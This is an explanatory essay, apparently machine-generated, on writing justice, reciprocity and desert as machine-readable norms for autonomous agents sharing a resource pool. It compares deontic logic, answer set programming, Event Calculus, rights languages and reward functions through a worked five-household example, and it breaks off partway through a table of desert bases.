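# Writing justice, reciprocity and desert as formal norms for autonomous agents

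## What the norm has to settle: justice, reciprocity and desert in a shared pool

Distributive justice is the branch of ethics and political philosophy that deals with how to share benefits and burdens among those who have claims on them. For most of its history, the parties were people, such as business partners, citizens of a city, or a state and its taxpayers. Computer scientists took up the same questions when they began to build systems in which many programs, belonging to different owners, draw on one stock of resources. Such programs need rules about who owes what to whom, written in a form they can follow. Much of the work centers on the ideas of reciprocity, which means returning like for like, and desert, which means getting what one has earned.

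Computer scientists call such programs agents. *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) defines an agent as an entity in some environment that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its objectives, a definition that includes humans. Its examples of software agents include programs that bid in online auctions, schedule air traffic or distribute resources in large storage facilities, often alongside people or in their place.

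Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, describe how open networks, distributed computing systems and infrastructure management systems all have to distribute pooled resources among autonomous agents of mixed origin. No single designer wrote all the agents, so nobody can simply program them to be generous. In a local energy grid, for example, each house's control software might feed solar power into a shared battery by day and draw on it at night. Research groups that pool their processors similarly have to divide computing time. In a file-sharing network, members' machines both upload and download pieces of files, and the network stops working if everyone only downloads.

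Fair shares also matter when agents negotiate for people. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the experiments that de Jong and colleagues review, the average offer is 40% of the sum and responders reject 16% of offers. The figures vary between cultures, but in all of them players rarely settle on the smallest possible offer, which purely self-interested players would propose and accept. A negotiating agent with no notion of a fair share is therefore likely to propose deals that people turn down.

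### Norms and just shares

Here, a norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, which the agent is able to break. The word can also mean an average or a widespread habit, but Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) set such meanings aside in favour of "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group".

A rule is a norm only if agents can break it. If the wiring of a shared battery drains 30 units from every house whatever the house's software decides, no norm is at work, because there is nothing to obey. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, quote an earlier definition of the field in which agents "can decide whether to follow" norms. They add that general directives cannot cover every case and that following one sometimes does the system no good, which is a reason not to wire in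 every rule. For example, a house might hold back power because a ventilator depends on it.

A norm is machine-readable if software can tell from it when it applies, what it requires and whether an agent has complied. "Members should pull their weight" meets none of these conditions. "At the end of each hour, every member must transfer its spare power to the pool" comes closer, although someone still has to define "spare".

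The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes its core definition from a sixth-century codification of Roman law, in which justice is "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". On this account, a recipient can demand a just share but can only ask for charity. Justice also requires that cases alike in relevant ways be treated alike, which is why it lends itself to rules. And it requires someone whose action affects the outcome. If a battery runs low because the sun did not shine, nobody has been wronged, but a manager can still share out the remaining charge unjustly.

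Questions of justice arise between two extremes that the philosopher David Hume described. Nobody needs rules about shares when goods are so abundant that everyone has all they could want, and Hume thought that in desperate scarcity everyone may take what they can. A common pool, meaning resources that several agents combine and then divide, usually falls between these extremes.

Dividing a pool is also different from righting a wrong. Corrective justice applies when one party has wrongly interfered with what another holds, and it requires the wrongdoer to make good the loss. If one house siphons power from its neighbour, it has to give the power back, even if the neighbour had more than its fair share. Distributive justice concerns several claimants and needs a criterion for comparing them.

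Aristotle put that criterion into mathematical form in the fourth century BC. According to Book 5 of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, a just distribution involves at least four terms, two persons and two shares, and the ratio between the shares must equal the ratio between the persons. Equals should therefore receive equal shares, and unequals should receive shares in proportion to the relevant difference between them. Quarrels start, Aristotle observes, when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. For any number of recipients the principle comes to

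share of agent *i* = pool × *m*ᵢ ÷ (sum of *m* over all agents)

where *m* is whatever makes one recipient's claim larger than another's. Aristotle saw that people agree on the formula and disagree about *m*. Everyone in his day accepted that awards should follow merit. Democrats identified merit with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence.

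Aristotle holds that partners should divide the common funds of a business in the ratio of what each put in. His *Politics* gives a similar case, in which it would be wrong for someone who contributed one mina (a sum of money) out of a hundred to share equally with the partner who contributed the rest. He thinks this reasoning would extend to a whole city only if people had founded the city to preserve and increase property, and he criticises the oligarchs for arguing as though they had. The right *m* therefore depends on what the association is for. A battery that investors bought to make money may call for a different norm from an identical battery that a village bought to keep everyone's heating on.

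### Desert, need and reciprocity

The usual form of a desert claim, which comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, is that someone deserves a certain treatment in virtue of some fact about them, called the desert basis. If a student deserves a high grade because her work was excellent, that excellence is the basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* includes a harder example, an employee who works hard, produces a lot, is loyal, and has a family illness to pay for. People may well agree that he deserves a raise and still disagree about why. A human employer can grant the raise without settling that disagreement, but a program also has to compute the next raise, for someone who is productive but not loyal, and that calculation requires a specified basis.

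Desert differs from entitlement, which depends on the rules already in force. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and caring one. The rich grandchild is legally entitled to the money, but the poor one may deserve some of it. Likewise, once the members of a pool have adopted a norm, each is entitled to what it prescribes but may not deserve that amount. The person writing the norm has to consider what members deserve beforehand, because there is no rule yet to appeal to.

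An agent's need is what it requires to function or to serve the people who rely on it. People sometimes describe need in terms of desert, as when they say that a sick child deserves care. A specifier is safer keeping the two separate, because allocating by need does not reward an agent for anything it has done, and an agent's need can be greatest when it has contributed least.

Aristotle thought that reciprocity "fits neither distributive nor corrective justice", but that it holds together any association based on exchange. The return must be proportionate to what one received, but need not be identical to it. Before a builder and a shoemaker can make a proportionate exchange, they must find how many shoes are worth a house.

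Reciprocity depends on dealings between parties, whereas desert depends on a fact about the recipient. Suppose that house E lent house B ten units last week, when B's panels were under repair. E's contribution to the pool has not changed, so a norm that rewards contribution gives E the same share as before. But B now has a reason to help E the next time E runs short, and house A, which received nothing from E, does not. This is direct reciprocity, which means treating another agent according to how it has treated you. If A helps E too, because it has heard that E lends to its neighbours, that is indirect reciprocity, which means treating another agent according to how it has treated third parties, as known through its reputation.

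Desert and reciprocity overlap. Wu's thesis, which defends the link between justice and desert, cites the popular maxim that people deserve to be treated as they have treated others, which makes past treatment of others the desert basis. The two still require different norms. A norm of desert needs one record per agent, while a norm of direct reciprocity needs a record of how each agent has treated each other agent, so five agents need five records for desert and twenty for direct reciprocity. The duty to give an agent what it is owed typically falls on whoever divides the pool under desert, but on the partner who received the benefit under direct reciprocity.

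### Five agents and one pool

A small example with five agents, A to E, makes these ideas easier to compare. Each agent acts for a household and has a need and a capacity, the most it could put into the pool in one round. The units could be kilowatt-hours or hours of processor time. Contributed units gain 20% in value once at least two agents contribute, perhaps because a joint battery wastes less power than several small ones. A contributes 50 units, B 30 and E 20, and the gain raises the pool from 100 to 120. The extra 20 units are the cooperative surplus, which is what agents produce together beyond the sum of what each would have alone.

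C and D both contribute nothing, but for different reasons. C is a free rider, because it could contribute 30 units and does not, but still takes a share if the norm allows it. D has no capacity and the largest need of the five. It is a dependant, an agent or person that needs a share but cannot contribute, either temporarily or permanently. C and D look the same in a ledger that records only contributions.

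The agents need 150 units in total, but the pool holds 120. The table shows the agents' figures and three simple ways to divide the pool.

| Agent | Capacity | Contribution | Need | Equal shares | By need | By contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 30 | 24 | 24 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| C (free rider) | 30 | 0 | 30 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| D (dependant) | 0 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 32 | 0 |
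| E | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 130 | 100 | 150 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Equal shares give each agent 120 ÷ 5 = 24 units. Division by need gives each agent 120 ÷ 150, or 80%, of what it needs. Division by contribution gives each agent 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2 units for every unit it put in.

All three satisfy Aristotle's formula. *m* is membership of the pool (1 for everybody) in the first, need in the second, and contribution in the third. Neither an instruction to "divide it fairly" nor an instruction to divide in proportion to merit specifies which of the three to use.

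Each division is also open to an obvious objection. Division by contribution leaves D with nothing, for a reason D can't control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to theories that limit justice to participants in a cooperative scheme, since they risk leaving out seriously disabled people. The other two divisions treat B and C alike, although B gave all it could and C gave nothing and still has the 30 units it held back.

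A vote would not settle the matter. If each agent votes for whichever division gives it more, equal shares and division by contribution tie at two votes each, with E indifferent. Equal shares and division by need tie at one vote each, with D and E on opposite sides. Division by contribution beats division by need by three votes to two, but the two outvoted agents are the free rider and the dependant, whose cases are very different.

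Philosophers disagree about fair division as much as the five agents do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sorts four modern theories by which personal characteristics each treats as morally arbitrary and so adjusts for. In its simplified model, John Rawls's theory adjusts for people's preferences, abilities and holdings of land. Ronald Dworkin's adjusts for abilities and land but holds people responsible for their preferences. The theory associated with Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne adjusts only for land, and Robert Nozick's adjusts for none of these, provided that people acquired their holdings legitimately. The same dispute arises over the pool. A and E both gave everything they had, and division by contribution gives A 60 units and E 24. Anyone who thinks the size of A's roof is a matter of luck will want to correct for it, while someone closer to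 Nozick will see no need to.

Even a norm based on need alone would leave a choice, because the pool is 30 units short. The norm could aim to meet as many agents' needs in full as possible, or to make the total shortfall as small as possible. The pool can fully meet the needs of any four agents that include E. The manager could satisfy A, B, C and E with 110 units and give the last 10 to D, or satisfy D, E and two of the other three and leave the remaining one with nothing. Minimizing the total shortfall is even less decisive, because every division that hands out all 120 units and gives no agent more than it needs has a shortfall of 30.

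### Filling the gaps

Choosing a principle does not define its terms. Five neighbours who agreed to divide the power by contribution would sort out the details as they came up, but software needs those details in advance, or at least a procedure for settling them.

"Contribution" might mean units delivered, in which case A gave more than twice what E gave. It might instead mean the fraction of capacity delivered, in which case A, B and E are all at 100%, C is at zero, and D's fraction is zero divided by zero, which a program cannot evaluate without a special instruction. The norm must also specify whether a unit delivered at noon, when every roof is producing, counts for as much as one delivered in the evening.

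Who measures the contributions matters just as much. Suppose the pool relies on agents' own reports, and E reports 40 units when it delivered 20. Reported contributions now total 120, so each agent receives exactly what it reported. E's share rises from 24 to 40, while A's falls from 60 to 50 and B's from 36 to 30.

The answer also depends on the period over which contributions are counted. If only this round counts, division by contribution gives C nothing. But if C had contributed 30 units in each of the previous nine rounds, a norm that averages over ten rounds would credit it with 27 units a round, and "free rider" would seem a harsh label for an agent that had missed one contribution.

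The definition of need also has gaps. The total of 150 units includes C's full need of 30, although C kept back 30 units, enough to cover it. If the norm counts only the need that an agent cannot meet from what it still holds, C's need falls to zero and the total falls to 120, which the pool covers exactly. This change in the definition removes the scarcity that made the choice so hard.

No one who specifies a norm will foresee every such case. Boella and colleagues note that the law gives certain people the power to decide whether something new falls under an old concept, such as whether a digital signature counts as a handwritten one. They argue that systems of agents need the same arrangement, because at some point automated reasoning from the rules alone is not enough.

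The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains that principles of distributive justice differ over what to distribute, to whom and on what basis. A specifier has to settle these questions and also decide who divides the pool, how and over what period to measure the basis, what agents owe to partners who have helped them, and how to treat agents that cannot contribute and agents that will not. The specifier must also decide who rules on unforeseen cases and which claim prevails when claims conflict. Equality, need and contribution are only three of the seven grounds for claims that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed, as Pitt and Mertzani (2024) report in *Distributive Justice*.

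## Choosing a formal language for the norm

Suppose the five households agree on one sentence: "Each member must contribute what it can; a member that does not loses its share for the round, unless it was unable." Software cannot act on this yet, because "what it can" is ambiguous. It might mean whatever a member could deliver on the day. In that case D, which can deliver nothing, complies without contributing, and the exception is unnecessary. But the pool's software might instead search its log for a transfer from each member. It would find none from D, and none from B on a day when B's panels are under repair, so both would need the exception to keep their shares.

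The sanction's effect also depends on how the pool divides its 120 units. If shares follow contributions, C already gets nothing, so the sanction changes nothing, and D still gets nothing under the exception. With equal shares, C loses 24 units and the other four members get 30 each. If shares follow need, removing C's claim ends the shortage.

The writer must make these choices in any formal language. Languages differ in what else the writer must specify and in what a machine can do with the result.

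### Institutional grammar

The lightest formal treatment is a grammar. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom divide institutional statements into up to five parts: who the statement applies to; whether they must, may or must not act; the action; the conditions; and the sanction, or "or else". They call a statement with all five parts a rule and one without the sanction a norm. The pool's sentence is therefore a rule in their vocabulary, and would become a norm if the households dropped the sanction.

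Frantz and Siddiki (2020), in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, revised the scheme. In their version, "or else" joins two complete statements, and the second has its own actor and its own action. Their example is that organic farmers must comply with the regulations, or else certifiers must revoke their certification. A further "or else" can deal with certifiers who fail to act. The pool's sentence has a hole here, because "loses its share" does not identify who takes the share away. If the households appoint a manager, the sentence looks like this in IG Script, the notation that Frantz (2025), in *IG Parser*, describes:

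```
A(member) D(must) I(transfer) Bdir(what it can) to Bind(the pool)
Cex(before the round closes)
O{ A(manager) D(must) I(withhold) Bdir(the member's share)
   Cex(for that round)
   Cac(unless the member was unable to transfer anything) }
```

A marks the actor, D the "must", I the action, Bdir its direct object and Bind its indirect object. Cex is an execution constraint, which limits how or when the actor performs the action. Cac is an activation condition, which determines when the statement applies. O marks the "or else".

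The duty to transfer has no activation condition, so by default it applies under all conditions. Read literally, the statement puts D under the duty too, so D breaks it every round but escapes the penalty. If the households think that D never owed anything, they should move the exception into the first statement. The amounts would stay the same, but a record of breaches would no longer list D.

Frantz's software checks that the brackets match and turns the statement into a table or a tree diagram, but the words inside the brackets remain ordinary English, so no program can work out from "what it can" how much C owes. The grammar is a good way to find missing parts before anyone writes code, and it also applies to statements other than rules about conduct. Bower-Bir (2020), in *Desert as a Parsimonious, Emergent Social Institution*, proposes using it to codify statements about who deserves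 what.

### Deontic logic and Chisholm's paradox

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its basic operator is O, so that Op means "it ought to be the case that p". With ¬ for "not", permission is ¬O¬p (there is no obligation to avoid p) and prohibition is O¬p. The simplest version, Standard Deontic Logic, adds three principles to ordinary logic, which Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, list as follows, with → for "if … then":

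- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- NEC: if logic alone proves p, then Op.

The system leaves out Op → p because C can have a duty to contribute and still not contribute. Logics of necessity include the corresponding principle, since whatever must be the case is the case.

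In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic cannot handle duties that arise from a breach. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbour. He ought to tell the neighbour he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell him if he does not go. He does not go. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) sets out this example in symbols. The pool's norm has the same structure as the example. Let c mean "C contributes what it can" and w mean "the manager withholds C's share".

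| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Oc | C ought to contribute. |
| O(c → ¬w) | It ought to be that if C contributes, the manager does not withhold its share. |
| ¬c → Ow | If C does not contribute, the manager ought to withhold its share. |
| ¬c | C does not contribute. |

Principles K and D make these four statements contradictory, although they seem consistent. Principle K turns O(c → ¬w) into Oc → O¬w, and since Oc holds, the manager ought not to withhold the share. But ¬c and ¬c → Ow together imply that the manager ought to withhold it, and principle D rules out having both obligations.

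Dropping axiom D does not help much. For any statement r, ¬w → (w → r) is a truth of logic, so NEC makes it obligatory, and two applications of K, using O¬w and Ow, then yield Or. Let r be "agent D hands its share to agent C". Because C failed to contribute, agent D has a duty to hand over its share and, by the same reasoning, a duty not to.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* covers other quick repairs. One is to write the sanction as O(¬c → w), with the whole conditional inside the operator. But that formula follows from Oc alone, as does O(¬c → r) for any r, so the duty to contribute would bring with it every conceivable sanction. Writing the protection of contributors as c → O¬w fails in a similar way, because in ordinary logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. Even where a repair avoids the contradiction, the logic may still yield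 O(c ∧ w), where ∧ means "and". This is a duty to bring about a round in which C contributes and loses its share anyway.

The trouble arises because O describes an ideal round, in which everyone contributes and the manager has nobody to sanction. The duty to sanction applies only after someone has failed to contribute. Philosophers call such duties contrary-to-duty obligations. Fines, apologies and repairs all depend on them, as does almost every norm for a shared pool.

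Giving each agent its own duty operator would block this derivation, because K would no longer combine C's duty to contribute with the manager's duty about C's share. But the paradox returns if the breach creates a duty for C itself, such as paying a surcharge in the next round that it would not have owed had it contributed.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones offered a more thorough solution in 2002. They write conditional duties as O(B/A), meaning that wherever A is a settled fact, B is obligatory if it is possible. The norm becomes O(c/T), O(¬w/c) and O(w/¬c), where T is any logical truth, so the first duty is unconditional. Their logic then derives an ideal obligation that C contribute and keep its share, and, given that C has settled on not contributing, an actual obligation that the manager withhold the share. The two do not contradict each other because they use different operators.

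The encyclopedia's objection is that there seem to be two ordinary obligations here that apply at different times, rather than two meanings of "ought", and that it is unclear which of the two operators should guide action. In the pool there is a practical answer, since C can act on the ideal duty until the round closes and the manager acts on the actual duty afterwards. The logic has also needed revision. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites a 2017 article by Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen on a conflict between some of Carmo and Jones's conditions, and the revised version that Carmo and Jones published in 2022.

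### An ethical argument checked by machine

Deontic logic has the advantage of allowing proof. In 2018, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller used Carmo and Jones's logic to encode an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs line by line. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves if they deny that every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

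The encoding makes the premises explicit. Whatever purpose an agent acts on is good from that agent's point of view, and so is whatever the purpose requires. Every purpose requires freedom and well-being, which an agent can have or lack. If something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, then from that point of view it ought to be the case. Whatever ought to be the case also ought to be possible, and it is possible only if nobody interferes with it. Having a right to something means that nobody ought to interfere with it. Isabelle verified that these premises and definitions imply that every purposive agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

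Gewirth's critics have mostly attacked the step from "I need this" to "I have a right to it". The encoding includes the link between goodness and obligation as a premise, so the machine check does not refute their objection, but it does show exactly what a critic has to reject. The proof also predates the 2022 revision of the logic, so anyone relying on it should run it again under the revised conditions. It establishes a right against interference, which would forbid the other households from cutting D's cable but does not determine how many of the 120 units D should get.

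### Defeasible rules

In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes an old conclusion. That suits proofs but is awkward for a norm with an exception, because learning that D was unable has to cancel the conclusion that D loses its share. A defeasible rule is a default that an exception can defeat. Gupta and colleagues use answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the standard example is that birds fly unless they are penguins. In this notation the pool's norm becomes:

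```
loses_share(X,R) :- member(X), closed(R),
                    not contributed(X,R), not unable(X,R).
unable(X,R) :- capacity(X,R,0).
```

X is any member and R is any round. The sign `:-` means "if", and commas mean "and". The condition `closed(R)` keeps the program from punishing everyone at the start of a round, when nobody has contributed yet. For C, the program finds neither a contribution nor an inability, so C loses its share. For D, it finds a capacity of zero, so the exception defeats the default.

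The writer can add exceptions to exceptions without touching the main rule. If C starts unplugging its panels just before each round, the second rule can become

```
unable(X,R) :- capacity(X,R,0), not unplugged_itself(X,R).
```

In answer set programming, `not contributed(a,1)` is true whenever the program cannot prove that A contributed in round 1. The stronger negation, `-contributed(a,1)`, is true only if the program can prove that A did not. If A's meter fails and the log has a gap, a norm written with `not` takes away A's share, while a norm written with `-` does not. Similarly, `not unable` leaves it to the member to prove that it could not contribute, whereas `-unable` requires proof that it could have. The choice of symbol therefore sets the burden of proof, and a programmer might make it without realising that it is a question of justice.

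Gupta and colleagues go further and represent obligations as constraints. An obligation to bring about p becomes the line `:- not p`, which excludes every possible world in which p does not hold. They report that this resolves the old paradoxes. Their translation turns O(q → p) and q → Op into the same line of code, although Chisholm's paradox depended on the difference between them. The programmer has to keep track of that difference by noting whether the program evaluates q in the actual world or in the acceptable one. If a program describing the actual round included the constraint requiring C to contribute, and C had failed to do so, the program would have no consistent answer and could derive nothing about the sanction.

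### Time, events and the power to sanction

Part of what makes Chisholm's example hard is that its formulas contain no dates. Temporal logics add them. In the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan survey languages with operators such as G ("always") and U ("until"). The duty to contribute could read

G((open ∧ able) → (¬close U contributed))

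which means that whenever a round opens for a member able to contribute, the round does not close until that member has done so. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, can then search for a run that breaks the norm. The survey notes a trade-off, in that the more a norm language can express, the more computation this kind of checking takes.

The Event Calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, describes how events start and end facts. Pitt and colleagues use it to write the rules of self-organising pools. A fact that can change over time, such as who holds the role of manager, is a fluent. The predicate `happensAt` records that an event occurred at a given time, `initiates` and `terminates` link events to the fluents they start and end, and `holdsAt` gives a fluent's value at a given time. The sanction in the pool's norm takes two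 rules, with M for the manager, T for the time and ← for "if":

```
close(M,R) initiates pow(M, withhold(X,R)) = true at T
   ← role(M) = manager holdsAt T
   ∧ role(X) = member holdsAt T
   ∧ contributed(X,R) = false holdsAt T
   ∧ unable(X,R) = false holdsAt T

withhold(M,X,R) initiates share(X,R) = 0 at T
   ← pow(M, withhold(X,R)) = true holdsAt T
```

Under the first rule, closing the round gives the manager the power to withhold the share of any member that could have contributed but did not. Under the second, using that power reduces the share to zero. If a log shows that A, B and E made their transfers, D registered its inability and the manager closed the round, a program can work out that the manager's only power at that point is to withhold C's share.

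Pitt and colleagues give a working example in Prolog, a logic programming language. In round 21 of a simulated pool, the head of the group allocated agent p about 0.40 units, but monitoring showed that p took 0.54. Agent g, which was due 0.41, found only 0.28 left and reported the violation. A query for the head's powers after the round returned two, the power to sanction p and the power to monitor more often.

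*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) uses a related language, C+, to distinguish power in this sense from permission and physical ability. Holding an object is a physical fact, while owning it is an institutional fact that only someone with the right role can create. In the paper's resource-sharing protocol, an agent can always send a request, but the chair ignores the request if the agent lacked the power to make it. The agent is not sanctioned, because it was not forbidden to ask.

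A norm writer can use the distinction between power and permission to decide what happens when a manager acts wrongly. Under the rules above, a manager has no power to withhold D's share, so an attempt to do so has no effect. In one of Pitt and colleagues' own rules, by contrast, the monitor has the power to exclude any member but permission to exclude only those under sanction, so an unjustified exclusion takes effect and the monitor is in breach. That version needs an appeal procedure, but it lets a manager act in an emergency that the rules did not anticipate.

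The Event Calculus can be used both to run a norm and to check afterwards whether everyone kept it, but someone has to specify the effect of every kind of event and keep an accurate log. Pitt and colleagues have a rule much like the pool's, that each agent must provide what it has available, and they point out that a monitor can measure what an agent provides but not what it has. This limit remains in any formal language. If C registers a fault in its panels, the rules above will treat C exactly as they treat D.

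### Formats for exchanging norms

Agents from different owners also need a common file format for norms. One option is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which grew out of licences for digital content. The World Wide Web Consortium adopted version 2.2 as a standard in February 2018. An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties, each with an action, the parties concerned and constraints such as a date or a maximum count. A permission can depend on a duty, so a policy for the pool could let a member draw its share if it has transferred its contribution. A second permission, limited to members with no capacity, would cover D. ODRL has no built-in term for "capacity", so the households would have to define one in a shared extension, and all their programs would have to interpret it the same way.

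LegalRuleML is closer to legal reasoning. The standards body OASIS approved version 1.0 of the language's core specification in August 2021. LegalRuleML lets users mark a rule as defeasible, record which rule overrides which, attach a penalty to a violation, and link each rule to the legal text and authority behind it. It is a format for writing rules, so a separate reasoning program has to apply them.

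Neither ODRL nor LegalRuleML has built-in terms for fairness over time. Suppose the households want every contributing member to receive at least 80% of the average share over any ten rounds. Checking this norm requires adding up each member's shares and comparing them with the other members' shares. An ODRL constraint compares one quantity with one value, so another program would have to calculate the averages and supply the result. A LegalRuleML formula could refer to a ten-round average, but another program would still have to calculate it. In both cases, the file that everyone agreed on would not contain the calculation that determines whether the shares are fair.

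### Reward functions and plain instructions

Instead of writing a norm, a designer could train agents on a reward, a number they learn to maximize. With equal shares and no sanction, C ends up with 54 units if it holds back, its own 30 plus a share of 24. If it contributes, the pool grows to 156 and C gets 31.2. A penalty for holding back therefore has to exceed 22.8 units for C to learn to contribute.

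If C holds back, it loses its share and is left with 30 units, 1.2 fewer than it would get by contributing. If pooling raised the value of contributions by 15% instead of 20%, C would get only 29.9 units for contributing and would do better to hold back and accept the sanction. Holding back would breach the norm at either rate, but an agent that only maximises reward treats the sanction as a loss to weigh against its gains, and will breach the norm whenever that leaves it with more.

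An agent built on a language model can instead use the households' sentence as written. It may deal sensibly with cases that nobody listed, such as a fire in C's battery. But two models may interpret "can" differently, and neither produces a derivation that the other households could check. A pool could also use both options, giving its agents the plain sentence and having the manager's software apply the Event Calculus version.

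| Form | What it gives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional grammar | Exposes missing actors, conditions and sanctions | Not executable; the phrases keep their ambiguity |
| Deontic logic | Proofs that a set of duties is consistent, or of what follows from it | Needs a special logic for duties after a breach |
| Defeasible rules | Executable and open to new exceptions | Gaps in the data count as evidence |
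| Event Calculus | Executable and checkable against a log, with powers and dates | Every event and effect has to be specified |
| ODRL, LegalRuleML | A common format across different owners' software | Shared vocabulary and reasoning come from elsewhere |
| Reward function | Agents can learn it by trial and error | Turns sanctions into prices; hard to read back |
| Plain instructions | No translation; can stretch to unforeseen cases | Interpretations vary and are hard to verify |

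### Norms and hard constraints

Another way to put the norm into practice is to make it impossible to break, as with the battery wired to drain every house. Computer scientists call this regimentation, and they disagree about whether a regimented rule is still a norm.

In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) present the case against regimentation and trace it to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot (1992) and Guido Governatori (2015). On this view, if an agent can only comply or stay out, the rule resembles a rule of chess more than a law. Deontic logic gives this view some support, because in a fully regimented system whatever ought to happen does happen, so Op → p holds after all. The operator O then adds nothing to a description of what happens, and the clause about members that fail to contribute never applies.

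Other writers use the word more broadly. The Journal of Applied Logics survey describes regimentation and sanctions as two ways of enforcing norms, although its own analysis is limited to norms that agents can violate. The philosopher James Moor was willing to regard machines with built-in good behaviour as moral agents of a limited kind. Bench-Capon and Modgil side with Kant against him, because they think an agent that could not have acted otherwise deserves no praise for acting rightly, but they concede that moral worth may not matter much in a machine.

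Bench-Capon and Modgil's main objection is a practical one, also raised by Boella and colleagues, that no designer can foresee every case. They want agents that can reason about the values behind a norm and break it when those values require it. In their preferred method, each argument for or against an action promotes some value, and one argument defeats another only if its value ranks at least as high. Suppose E is the house that holds back power for a ventilator. The argument that E should contribute like everyone else promotes fairness, and it defeats E's health argument only for an audience that ranks fairness at least as high as health. Someone still has to choose the ranking, and an agent that can make exceptions may make some for bad reasons.

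Sanctions work only if the system can observe violations, so the sensible choice between sanctions and regimentation may differ between parts of the norm. The battery can easily limit each member to their share, since it measures every unit that leaves it. Forcing members to contribute "what they can" is harder, because the system would need data on what each household could spare that evening. Automating the sanction is technically simple, but if the log wrongly shows D as able to contribute, D loses its power at once and no manager can prevent it.

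## Specifying desert: what is rewarded, how it is measured, in what proportion

The households can write a rule about desert in a formal language, but they still have to decide what the rule will reward. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives Feinberg's form as "S deserves M in virtue of B". A norm of this form has to specify the deserving party (S), the treatment (M) and the desert basis (B), as in "A deserves 60 units because it contributed 50".

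The entry for S is ambiguous because A is both a household and the software that acts for it, so the norm needs a fourth field stating whether the deserving party is the agent or the person it acts for. Suppose C's owners never chose to hold back power, but their software came set to do so. If the software is the deserving party, withholding C's share penalizes a household for something it did not do. If the household is the deserving party, it is responsible for its software, much as an employer is responsible for an employee. The choice also determines what happens to B's record if its owners replace their software. A record attached to the household stays there, while one attached to the software moves with it to its next home.

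Philosophers disagree about what can deserve anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feinberg allowed that non-persons can deserve things, and a beautiful ancient city might deserve to be preserved. Writers who think that desert requires responsibility would exclude cities and probably most software. The pool can largely avoid this dispute, because software has no use for electricity. The households could treat themselves as deserving the power and keep a separate reliability rating for each program, which the manager uses to decide whose readings to check.

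A desert claim can also specify who owes the treatment, and when. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Desert*, a worker now deserves a raise from her boss on September 1. Everyday claims often omit these details. The old McDonald's motto "You deserve a break today" does not identify anyone who has to provide the break.

Bower-Bir's proposal to codify desert statements in the institutional grammar helps here, because the grammar requires an actor. In IG Script, a norm of desert for the pool might look like this:

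```
A(manager) D(must) I(credit) Bdir(1.2 units for every unit transferred)
   to Bind(the household whose agent made the transfer)
Cex(when the round closes)
Cac(if the agent transferred power during the round)
O{ A(members) D(must) I(replace) Bdir(the manager) }
```

The original claim was about what the household deserves, but the norm here expresses it as someone else's duty towards the household. The grammar has no separate field for the desert basis, so the basis is expressed partly in the activation condition and partly in the rate of 1.2 units. The grammar is also no help in choosing a basis. Bower-Bir defines justice as rewarding desert in every context, but thinks that who deserves what, and why, depends on the context.

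Philosophers have proposed general limits on what can serve as a basis for desert, and a norm writer can use them as checks. Feinberg's aboutness principle requires the basis to be a fact about the deserving party, so the manager cannot credit B for a transfer that A made. The responsibility principle requires the deserving party to be responsible for the basis, which would exclude the size of a roof. This principle is controversial, because restaurant customers who fall ill from spoiled food seem to deserve compensation for something they did not bring about. Compensation, which makes up for a loss, can conflict with reward, which recognizes an achievement. The temporality principle requires the basis to exist already, so E cannot deserve extra power today for units it will deliver tomorrow.

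### Candidate bases

Each basis supplies a different *m* for Aristotle's formula. The table shows the data required for each basis and the resulting division of the 120 units.

| Basis | Data needed | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Metered transfers | 60 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Effort | Transfers and capacities | 40 | 40 | 0 | ? | 40 |
| Ability | Capacities | 46.2 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 0 | 18.5 |
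| Compliance | A duty and a record of who kept it | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Usefulness | Transfers and their value to others | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

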